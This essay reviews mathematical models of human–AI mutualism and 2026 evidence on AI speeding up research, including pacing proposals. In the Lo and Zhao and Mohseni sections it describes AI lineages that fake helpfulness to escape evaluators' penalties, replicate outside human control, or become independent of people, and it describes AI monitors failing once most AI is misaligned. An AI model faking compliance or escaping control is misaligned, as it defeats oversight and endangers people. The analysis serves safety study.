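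The ceiling matters for Chakraborty's proof that an equilibrium exists. The proof argues that the penalty for large values eventually outweighs everything else in the score, so the score must have a maximum. This requires a ceiling on every variable, or else a positive definite A, at least among the variables that have no ceiling. The paper explicitly allows ν to be zero for some variables, and then the theorem can fail. In the two-variable example with w = 1 and no ceiling, adding the equations gives

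dx1/dt + dx2/dt = 2

so the total rises forever and there is no equilibrium.

This case is not unusual for the model. When Chakraborty builds up the score term by term, only AI development receives a ceiling. The coupling between people and AI acts on viability, trust and legitimacy. An AI agent's development is coupled only to the development of other AI agents. Taken literally, the model therefore caps the one variable that human–AI mutualism doesn't push up. Giving every variable a ceiling repairs the proof, but the proof then assumes boundedness instead of deriving it.

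### When only one side gains

Mutual coupling in the theorems is symmetric, so a person's effect on an AI agent always equals the agent's effect on the person. Suppose an agent supplies exactly what someone needs and gets nothing useful back. The match is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other. The model averages these to 0.5 and uses that value in both directions, so it includes a benefit to the agent that doesn't exist.

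The problem comes from having everyone increase the same score, so a more careful matching score wouldn't solve it. Fruchart and Vitelli (2026), in *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*, explain that systems driven by one such quantity must have symmetric mutual effects and can settle only at fixed points. This rules out predator–prey cycles, for example.

For people and AI, the omission is serious. Suppose that people help AI with a strength of 1, and AI harms people with a strength of 1:

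dx1/dt = 1 − x1 − x2

dx2/dt = 1 − x2 + x1

People end at 0 and AI at 1. A model that uses a single score can include only the average of the two effects. That average is zero, so the model would predict no interaction and leave both at 1.

Unequal benefits are less of a problem. If both partners gain but one gains more, changing the units can make the two effects equal, just as counting bees in hundreds changed the benefit strengths but not the gain of the loop. This doesn't work when one effect is zero or negative.

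With a single score, society in the model also never moves in a direction that lowers its own coexistence. Chakraborty proves this as a theorem, but it follows directly from how the model defines change. The equations therefore can't represent how everyone can end up worse off when companies race each other or when each government hopes another will pay for oversight. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) cite Chakraborty's model as a study of equilibrium and stability, and ask instead whether natural selection would sustain such a mutualism as AI becomes more autonomous.

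### Simulated governance

For the simulations, Chakraborty replaced the full network with four averages: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Chakraborty ran them to see whether the predicted outcomes appear, and none of the parameters comes from measurements of a real society.

One set of runs varied the starting levels of AI development and governance over a grid of 35 by 35 points:

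| Outcome | Share of starting points |
|---|---|
| Coexistence | 52.5% |
| AI domination | 40.5% |
| Lock-in with little benefit to either side | 7.0% |

The outcome depended most on the starting level of AI development. Low and moderate levels led to coexistence from most starting levels of governance, and high levels led to domination, with a narrow band of lock-in between them. The percentages depend on the range of the grid, so they aren't probabilities. If the grid had extended to higher levels of AI development, the share that ended in domination would probably have been larger.

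These runs also fall outside the main theorem. Under that theorem, every starting point leads to the same end state, but in these runs the same parameters lead to three different end states, depending on the starting point. This behavior is closer to the thresholds of obligate mutualists.

A second comparison changed the strength of governance:

| | Moderate governance | No governance | Too much governance |
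|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence index | 0.991 | 0.320 | 0.352 |
| Domination index | 0.000 | 0.452 | 0.000 |
| Average conflict | 0.060 | 0.374 | 0.207 |
| Recovery time | 23.2 | 41.4 | 67.8 |

The gap between 0.991 and the other two scores comes partly from how the coexistence index is defined. The index is high when human viability, AI development and governance are all high and conflict is low, so a society scores lower simply for lacking governance or for having rules that hold back AI development. The separate results are more informative. Without governance, human viability also collapsed and conflict rose about sixfold, neither of which follows from the definition of the index.

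Chakraborty also tested how the simulated societies responded to shocks. With moderate governance, they recovered from shocks to trust, physical conditions or governance in 4.0 to 7.4 time units. With too much governance, they recovered quickly from shocks to trust and physical conditions but took 85 time units to recover from a shock to governance. The society without governance also recovered quickly, but only to its usual state of high conflict, so fast recovery alone doesn't show that a society is doing well.

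In a sensitivity analysis, the benefit to people and the benefit to AI had the largest influence on the coexistence index, with importance scores of 0.241 and 0.227. Conflict caused by asymmetry followed at 0.215, and it had the largest influence on conflict itself, at 0.608. Raising the benefit to AI helped only up to a point, after which domination increased. The simulations can show this because they vary the two benefits separately. Their results therefore depend in large part on asymmetry, which the theorems exclude.

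### What the model can still teach

Chakraborty acknowledges several of these limits. The model doesn't capture strategic adaptation, hidden information or deliberate misrepresentation, and its theorems don't describe what happens when the stability condition fails. Chakraborty expects several equilibria, lock-in, polarisation and domination in that case, and proposes adding random shocks, networks that change over time, and governments and companies that pursue their own aims. The framework also leaves open whether advanced AI systems have moral status.

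Hidden information is probably the model's most damaging omission. In the model, governance acts directly on the state of an AI system, as if regulators could observe it perfectly. If a system only looked compliant, governance would no longer act on its true state, and stronger penalties might make it look more compliant without improving its behaviour.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a different model that draws partly on measurements. It tracks human skill and the share of tasks that people hand over to AI. Skill grows with practice and fades with disuse, while AI capability stays fixed, so the influence runs only from AI to people. The rate of forgetting is estimated from published studies. In one, after using AI for 12 weeks, endoscopists detected 21% fewer precancerous growths without it, which corresponds to a loss of about 2% a week in the model.

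Each of these rates is based on a single observed decline. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports the rates but not their prediction that skill will collapse suddenly once AI is capable enough. Still, an employer could implement their version of governance. In their simulations with highly capable AI, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without it raised long-run skill from 0.159 to 0.305, on a scale where 1 is full skill.

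Chakraborty's design principles are more general. AI should give and receive value, people should be able to reverse its deployment and challenge its decisions, its development should be bounded, and its use shouldn't erode people's judgement. The equations don't establish these principles, and several were built into the score from the start.

In the two-partner example without a ceiling, governance has to exceed w − 1, so rules that are just strong enough at w = 1.2 are too weak at w = 1.5. More useful AI raises w, and more people and agents in contact raise the total coupling even if w stays the same. If something like this holds outside the model, a fixed set of rules could stop working because the relationship has become more beneficial, even if neither side has become hostile.

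## A model of selection among AI systems that depend on people

In most models of mutualism, the modeller sets how much each species, such as a flower and a bee, gains from the other. Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) does much the same for people and AI. Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead let natural selection determine how much AI systems help people. They start from Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist.

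Machines also compete with each other, which is a problem for Butler's idea. Suppose one family of AI systems devotes resources to public health, and people become richer and support AI more generously. Every family gains from this support, but only the first gave up resources to produce it, so it grows more slowly than its rivals. Helpful behaviour therefore dies out, even though all the families depend on people. Helping can survive only if people return more to the systems that help than to the others.

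### Instances, lineages and shared failures

The individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share an inherited policy, such as the members of a model family, form a lineage. Each instance earns resources that are used to create new instances in the next cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year.

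An instance takes one of two actions in each cycle. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on replication. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure. Lo and Zhao use "aligned" to describe only behaviour, not what AI systems want. All instances in a lineage have the same probability f of taking the aligned action, so f is also the share of the lineage that is aligned.

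Each cycle has probability p of a shock that hits all instances at once, such as a fault in shared infrastructure or a loss of power. After a shock, an instance leaves successors only if someone restores it. People restore an aligned instance with probability q, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − q. At q = 1, they restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones, and at q = 0.5 they are equally likely to restore either kind.

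### How much alignment selection favours

Suppose first that targeting is perfect and AI can't restore itself. In a normal cycle, a lineage's growth is proportional to 1 − cf, because aligned instances replicate less. In a shock, only the aligned share f survives. Growth compounds, so the lineage that eventually outnumbers the others is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf) + constant

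Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

p/f = (1 − p)c / (1 − cf)

and therefore f = p/c. If shocks come once in 50 cycles (p = 0.02) and helping costs a tenth of an instance's earnings (c = 0.10), selection favours an aligned share of 0.20. The next table compares lineages after 49 normal cycles and one shock:

| Aligned share | Relative growth in a normal cycle | Share that survives the shock | Final size relative to the largest |
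|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.08 |

The self-directed lineage grows fastest until the shock eliminates it. Alignment protects a lineage from the shock but slows its growth, so a lineage can have too much of it. The fully aligned lineage loses nothing in the shock, but by then it has grown too slowly and falls behind.

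People also make mistakes, and AI may be able to restore some instances itself. Let u be this autonomous restoration as a fraction of human restoration capacity. The share that survives a shock is then proportional to (1 − q) + u + (2q − 1)f, and the same calculation gives

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q + u) / (2q − 1)

or zero if this is negative. At p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the favoured shares are:

| Targeting accuracy | u = 0 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.2 |
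|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours no alignment if people target protection with about 85.5% accuracy or less, even when AI depends on them completely. If targeting is perfect, alignment disappears once autonomous restoration reaches about a fifth of human capacity. Accuracy matters so much because mistakes lead people both to leave some instances that helped them unprotected and to protect some that didn't.

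These results assume that people help AI only after shocks. If people also reward aligned instances in normal cycles, selection favours full alignment once (2q − 1)B is at least c, where B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings. With c = 0.10 and 95% accuracy, a reward of about 11% is enough. With the same c and perfect targeting, a 5% reward halves the net cost of helping, which doubles the favoured share from 0.20 to 0.40.

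### How AI can come to need people less

A lineage can also insure itself by investing in its own backups. With perfect targeting and c = 0.10, spending 1% of earnings on aligned behaviour ensures that humans would restore a tenth of the lineage. If spending the same 1% on backups would restore more than that, selection favours backups alone. The lineage in the example then still spends 2% of its earnings on insurance, but none of it benefits people. This switch is abrupt, unlike the gradual decline in the last table.

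Dependence can weaken even without better backups. Suppose people have enough capacity to restore a million instances after a shock, and AI can restore a tenth of its instances without them. As AI multiplies, the human help available to each instance shrinks, while its own capacity stays the same:

| AI instances | Human capacity per instance | u | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
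| 1.5 million | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 million | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 3 million | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 |

Hale and Valdovinos list this kind of dilution, in which benefits weaken as recipients multiply, among the mechanisms that let mutualists coexist stably, however strong the interaction. But the recipients in those ecological models also limit their own growth. In Lo and Zhao's model, dilution limits AI only if AI cannot grow without people. If AI can grow without them, it keeps multiplying while its incentive to help people shrinks and finally disappears.

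Whether AI can grow alone depends on the sign of

p ln h + (1 − p) ln m

where m is the number of successors that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal cycle, and h is the number it leaves after a shock without human help. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, p = 0.05 and m = 1.5. The expression is then positive if AI can restore just one instance in 2,200 by itself. Shocks are rare enough there, and normal growth fast enough, for a few survivors to rebuild the population.

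The dilution result also depends on how people divide their help. In the model, the help per restored instance depends on the total number of instances, not on how many qualify, so people leave most of their capacity unused when few instances are aligned. If they divided all of it among the instances they restore, alignment would become more valuable as it became rarer. With perfect targeting and the numbers above, the favoured share would still be 0.10 at 10 million instances and would approach zero without reaching it as the number of instances grew. With 95% accuracy, it would reach zero at 20 times as many instances as under Lo and Zhao's rule.

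### Who pays for the targeting

It takes effort for people to work out which AI systems have helped them. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who make the effort to target helpful systems and those who restore AI indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally from aligned AI, targeting is a public good. Only the careful group makes the effort, so it has fewer descendants and gradually disappears, and AI alignment disappears with it.

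If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only above a critical mass. At p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, with AI fully dependent on people, at least 71% of people must target perfectly before selection favours any alignment. Below that share, careful people bear the burden of targeting without yet getting any benefit from it.

The free-rider problem seems realistic, but the mechanism seems less so. In the model, careful habits are inherited, and they spread or vanish over many generations through differences in human reproduction. In reality, companies and governments make most decisions about which AI systems to fund or restart, and they can change their rules within months. The model also leaves out a government's ability to make everyone share the cost of evaluation.

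### How much alignment people need

Selection among AI systems may favour some alignment without favouring enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao give the human population a growth rate per generation of

g + E(fG − (1 − f)L)

Here g is the growth rate without AI, G is the gain from aligned activity and L is the loss from self-directed activity. E is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person and may level off at a maximum, Emax. At maximum exposure, the human population grows only if f is above

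(L − g/Emax) / (G + L)

With g = 0.1, Emax = 1 and G = L = 0.2, this required share is 0.25:

| Aligned share | Human growth, no exposure | Half exposure | Full exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The share of 0.20 that selection favours under perfect targeting is too small here. People would do well at first and start to decline only once AI became abundant. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population eventually falls to zero if AI can outgrow people without their help and the favoured share is below the required share.

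Nothing in the model makes the favoured share match the required share. The favoured share depends on shocks, resource use, targeting and restoration, while the required share depends on how AI activity affects people. If two services use the same resources and people reward them equally, an AI lineage gains no more from one that saves many lives than from one that saves few. If the required share were only 0.10, an accuracy of 90% would keep some alignment in the AI population, but people would need an accuracy of about 91.5% to survive.

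Human population size can create a feedback loop. Suppose a larger population can do more to restore AI. For this part of the analysis, Lo and Zhao assume that help is not diluted, since one software patch can repair every copy. If AI can also restore itself, a growing human population makes human help relatively more valuable. Selection then favours more alignment, which helps the population grow further. A shrinking population has the opposite effect, so a decline can reinforce itself.

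Chance can determine which of the two outcomes occurs. In two simulations with identical parameters and starting populations, AI was hit by five shocks during the first human generation in one run and by one in the other. The five shocks held AI back long enough for the human population to grow and for alignment to pass the required share. In the run with one shock, AI multiplied too quickly, and the human population went into permanent decline. Alignment passed the required share within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulated sequences of shocks.

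If AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive people to extinction. In another simulation, the favoured share stayed at 0.20, below the 0.32 that people needed. The human population shrank, along with its capacity to restore AI. The AI population then collapsed at the next shocks, people recovered, and AI began to grow again. Dependence alone prevented extinction, even though there was too little alignment for people to thrive.

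### Coexistence without a stable equilibrium

Lo and Zhao prove that people and AI coexist in the sense that both populations grow to infinity. Neither population limits its own growth, so growth continues even if exposure levels off, as it did for pollinators with saturating benefits but no crowding.

This is closer to what Vandermeer and Boucher meant when they accepted unbounded growth as evidence that both species persist. It helps identify which population is at risk of extinction, but it reveals little about how many people there would be, how they would live or how much influence they would keep. AI could outgrow people so quickly that there were billions of instances per person, and the result would still count as coexistence as long as the human population kept growing.

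Coexistence in this sense may not be mutualism. In the example above, people survive if the aligned share is above 0.25, but AI benefits them on balance only if that share is above 0.5. At a share of 0.3 and full exposure, their growth rate is 0.02, compared with 0.10 without AI. If ordinary crowding were added to the human equation, the population would settle at a fifth of the size it would reach without AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires people to be better off than they were before AI.

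Limits on AI could improve the outlook for people. If a limit held exposure at half its maximum, the human population in the example would grow at 0.04 even with an aligned share of 0.20. A ceiling on the number of instances would also stop the dilution of human help. Lo and Zhao treat energy and hardware as sources of shocks, but they don't include a steady limit on how much AI these resources can support.

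### Penalties and what follows them

For now, people can also control AI more directly, by refusing to deploy or fund systems that seem self-directed. In a version of the model without shocks, Lo and Zhao represent this refusal as a penalty on a system's number of successors. A system can avoid the penalty by helping people, only appearing to help, or replicating outside human control. Suppose helping reduces earnings by 10%, faking help by 15%, and escape by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. Selection then favors genuine help over the other two only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

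A weaker penalty makes self-direction the best option. A stronger one favours faking, because evaluators sometimes punish genuinely helpful systems by mistake but never punish successful fakers. If evaluators halved their error rate to 5%, any penalty above about 11% would favour genuine help, with no upper limit. Reducing evaluators' errors may therefore encourage genuine help more than increasing the penalty would.

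Alignment can also fade after controls end. If helping people reduces a lineage's growth by 5% per cycle and people then restore AI systems regardless of alignment, the ratio of a fully aligned lineage to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its initial value over 50 cycles. People may also become less able to impose penalties as AI becomes more reliable. In the model, staying able to work without AI takes resources and helps only when AI fails, so fewer people keep that ability when failures are rarer.

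### How far the assumptions hold

The central mechanism depends on rare failures that would wipe out AI unless people restored it. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they have no record of such events, so p is a guess. It is also unclear how people would target their help. If one patch repairs every copy of a model, it helps the copies that ignored people as well as those that helped them. People could still choose which copies get computing power to restart, but a company would probably want to restart its whole product.

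Another assumption is that instances in a lineage fail together but act independently. Copies of one model may well behave differently because their tasks differ, but they could change their behaviour together. Lo and Zhao work out the extreme case in which they all take the same action in each cycle. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. At p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, full alignment requires an accuracy of about 99.4% or, if targeting is perfect, autonomous restoration below about 0.6% of human capacity. These limits are far stricter than 85.5% and a fifth.

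Most of the results also assume that AI reaches the favoured share immediately, even though selection near that share is weak. In the first example, a lineage with an aligned share of 0.20 outgrows one with 0.10 by only 0.4% per cycle, so its size relative to the other takes about 177 cycles, or 44 to 177 years, to double. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, populations that started highly aligned took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to the favoured share, and p, c and q would surely change in that time.

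AI systems can change faster than this if they learn. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares selection on inherited behaviour with two faster processes. In the first, AI systems pass on what they learn. In the second, they also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. The second is the fastest of the three when learning is effective enough. Faster adaptation makes the assumption of immediate adjustment more reasonable, but only if AI adapts towards whatever maximises its own replication, and developers can train it towards something else.

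Writers disagree about whether natural selection is the right description of how AI systems evolve. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour selfish AI systems over ones that are altruistic towards people. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) replies that AI is still closer to a domesticated animal, because people control its reproduction and choose the traits they want. It sees the danger in an open environment where AI reproduces without supervision, which it considers some way off. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) suggests that such an environment may be closer, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation.

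Lo and Zhao's model can represent either situation, since a breeder is someone who rewards or penalises particular behaviour. The outcome depends on whether breeders reward the right behaviour. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for being useful and pleasing, to the point of sycophancy, and concludes that AI has no reason to seek domination. But a system that pleases its users may not benefit them, and in the model, rewarding one that doesn't lowers the targeting accuracy. Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable criteria for when an AI deployment can evolve enough to need controls on its replication.

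Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion about dependence with a bargaining model in which AI keeps whatever it doesn't need to give people. In this model, an AI system that doesn't care about people leaves them at most the fraction of its output that depends on them. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of those resources to be as well off as before. Exchange can then keep them that well off until AI can produce 90% of its output alone. This limit isn't comparable to Lo and Zhao's limit of a fifth, because Mohseni measures independence in production and Lo and Zhao measure it in recovery from shocks.

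Mohseni also considers competition between AI variants. A variant that leaves people 10% of its resources loses out to one that leaves them nothing, unless monitors take away at least 10% of the second variant's resources on average. Monitors that catch half of the offenders and confiscate half of their resources would be enough. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, though, this protection fails once more than 60% of the population is misaligned. In Lo and Zhao's model without shocks, the expected penalty must likewise exceed what an AI gives up by helping. They add the insurance effect, which can preserve some alignment even when helping puts an AI at a net disadvantage in normal times.

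That effect alone rarely keeps the favoured share above the required share. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, with AI fully dependent on people, and it did so in only 2.4% of them. When they made the ranges for shocks, costs, accuracy and the required share all more favourable, the figure rose to 99.7%, so it reflects the chosen ranges more than the probability of survival. With the original ranges, adding a 20% reward in normal cycles raised the figure from 2.4% to 36.4%. Customers already pay AI companies in normal times, so how closely those payments follow real benefits to people may matter more than who restores AI after a rare disaster.

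## What limits the exchange between people and AI systems in 2026

Chakraborty and Lo and Zhao had to guess most of the numbers in their models. Some measurements of the real exchange between people and AI now exist, though nobody collected them to fit an ecological model. An ecologist would first decide what to count.

Headcount is a poor measure for people because the human population barely changes in the months between one AI model and the next. AI might instead raise how much people get done. For AI, the closest thing to population density is the computing power that runs it. Companies earn money from customers with each unit and spend some of it on more units, so computing power multiplies somewhat like a population.

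This is only an analogy. AI systems don't reproduce as organisms do, since companies design each new model and decide how many copies to run. A model can also become more capable without more computing power, whereas a population of bees grows only by adding bees. "Density" therefore has to cover both the amount of computing power and what each unit of it can do.

### What people gain

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day. On average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week would raise output by about 18% if the freed hours were as productive as the rest.

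The time saved doesn't readily lead to discoveries. About 41% of the researchers had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, compared with about 25% whose backlog had shrunk, and many wanted help checking what AI produced. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages of research as the earlier ones get easier. AI helps less in the laboratory, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The researchers estimated their own time savings, and most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI.

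In a case from Google DeepMind, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the result, Penadés described the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched the team's. But Penadés knew it was right only because of the years of laboratory work, and another team would still have had to test it.

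Two other AI companies have studied how scientists use their products. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), based on 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models, found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well rather than on the problems they consider hardest.

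Finding out whether the benefit levels off would require measuring it at several levels of AI, as Morris and colleagues did with visits to flowers. The closest evidence is a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027, which means they expected the gain to keep rising, but more slowly. However, the 2025 figure relies on memory, and the 2027 figure is a forecast.

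### Do bottlenecks cap the gain?

Liao and colleagues repeat a common worry in economics that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks stay slow. The size of the effect depends on how the tasks combine.

Suppose a scientist spends half the time on analysis and half on experiments, and AI makes the analysis k times faster. If every discovery needs a fixed amount of each, the time per discovery falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/k, so output rises by a factor of

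2k / (k + 1)

This relationship follows the same type II curve as the foraging bee's, with the time experiments take in place of handling time. Output can at most double, however fast the analysis becomes.

The opposing view is that one kind of work can partly replace the other. Better analysis might identify the few experiments worth running, for example. Economists often represent this with a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. If both powers are one half, output rises by √k:

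| Speed-up in analysis | Output, fixed proportions | Output, Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |

The two views differ little until AI is much faster than people, so modest gains can't show which is right. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If the threefold speed-up applied to half of the work, fixed proportions would give 1.5 times as much value and Cobb–Douglas 1.7 times, both within the reported range.

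Larger speed-ups are more informative, but people disagree about how to interpret them. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's total output. The argument assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

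Growth can level off even when the benefit has no ceiling. If the two partners in the shared example each receive 1.5√N instead of 1.5N, they settle at a density of 4, because crowding grows in proportion to N and eventually exceeds any multiple of √N. So whether bottlenecks cap the benefit to people may matter less than whether anything limits AI's growth as crowding limits a population's.

### What AI gets from people

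People supply AI with money, chips, electricity, data and review. A growing share of the money comes from customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue.

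That loop has a limit, because customers can't spend more than they have. Anthropic puts its potential market at $30 trillion, and Todd estimates that its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company with $30 billion in revenue would reach $30 trillion in three years, so revenue growth must slow fairly soon. But a limit that high does little to restrain growth before then, just as saturation did little to restrain the bees with very short handling times.

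The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate, but not data, as limits on progress inside the company. Computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease, and the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

One limit is the time people have to review AI systems' work. By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. A researcher who did nothing but check that work would have about 2.6 hours for each eight-hour agent day, and half that if the ratio doubled. In the six months before the post, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

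Skimping on review lets bad work through. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes to their code that passed the automated tests in a standard benchmark. Newer agents are probably better, but they also attempt harder work, which takes longer to check.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI could take over part of its human partner's role by doing AI research. Companies would then need fewer people to improve their models, but they would still need chips, electricity and money.

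The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks:

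| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain it. But the tasks behind these scores have clear answers, and an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may exaggerate the change. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

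In informal polls described by Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both this estimate and a twofold speedup could be roughly right.

Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of the total growth, it must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double while training compute grows as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for other causes. Software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important in a Cobb–Douglas function, software progress scales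 with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up 4- to 9-fold. Cotra then raises the figure to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, separate from the compute that trains its main models. Tadepalli models software progress as the product of labour raised to the power 0.55 and experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. To make progress 2.5 times as fast, labour alone would have to rise 5.3-fold, but if experiment compute also rises 2.5-fold, labour has to rise only 2.5-fold.

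Whether the acceleration continues depends on a race between better AI researchers and harder ideas. Let A be the efficiency of the software. Suppose AI does all the research, its labour rises in proportion to A, and experiment compute stays fixed, so that only √A gets through. If harder ideas slow progress by a factor of A^β, then in suitable units

dA/dt = A × A^(0.5 − β)

Starting from A = 1:

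| β | Efficiency at time 5 | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | infinite | Faster than exponential |
| 0.5 | 148 | Exponential |
| 0.7 | 32 | Slower than exponential, without limit |

None of these has an equilibrium. Harder ideas slow the growth but don't bound it, so any ceiling has to come from something the equation leaves out, such as physical limits on computation. The top row resembles the seed-dispersal model when help weakened crowding so much that each addition sped up the next.

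Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That result depends heavily on a quantity like β, which the public evidence doesn't determine. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

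AI development still depends on people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If AI research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, progress depends more on the tasks agents complete least often.

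Dependence on people for research labour differs from the dependence in Lo and Zhao's model, which concerned recovery after a disaster. AI could do all of its own research and still be unable to build a chip factory or restart a power station. Its developers would still decide what to train, unless they handed over that decision too.

### Pacing as an imposed limit

If AI research has no crowding of its own, governments or companies could impose a limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar appeal a few days earlier. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Pachocki wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory.

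In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. The legislation would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait works like a bee's handling time, because a company couldn't use its new model for research until the wait was over. With a 90-day wait:

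| Days to build the next model | Generations per year, no wait | Generations per year, with the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 365 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 90 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 365 | 4.0 |

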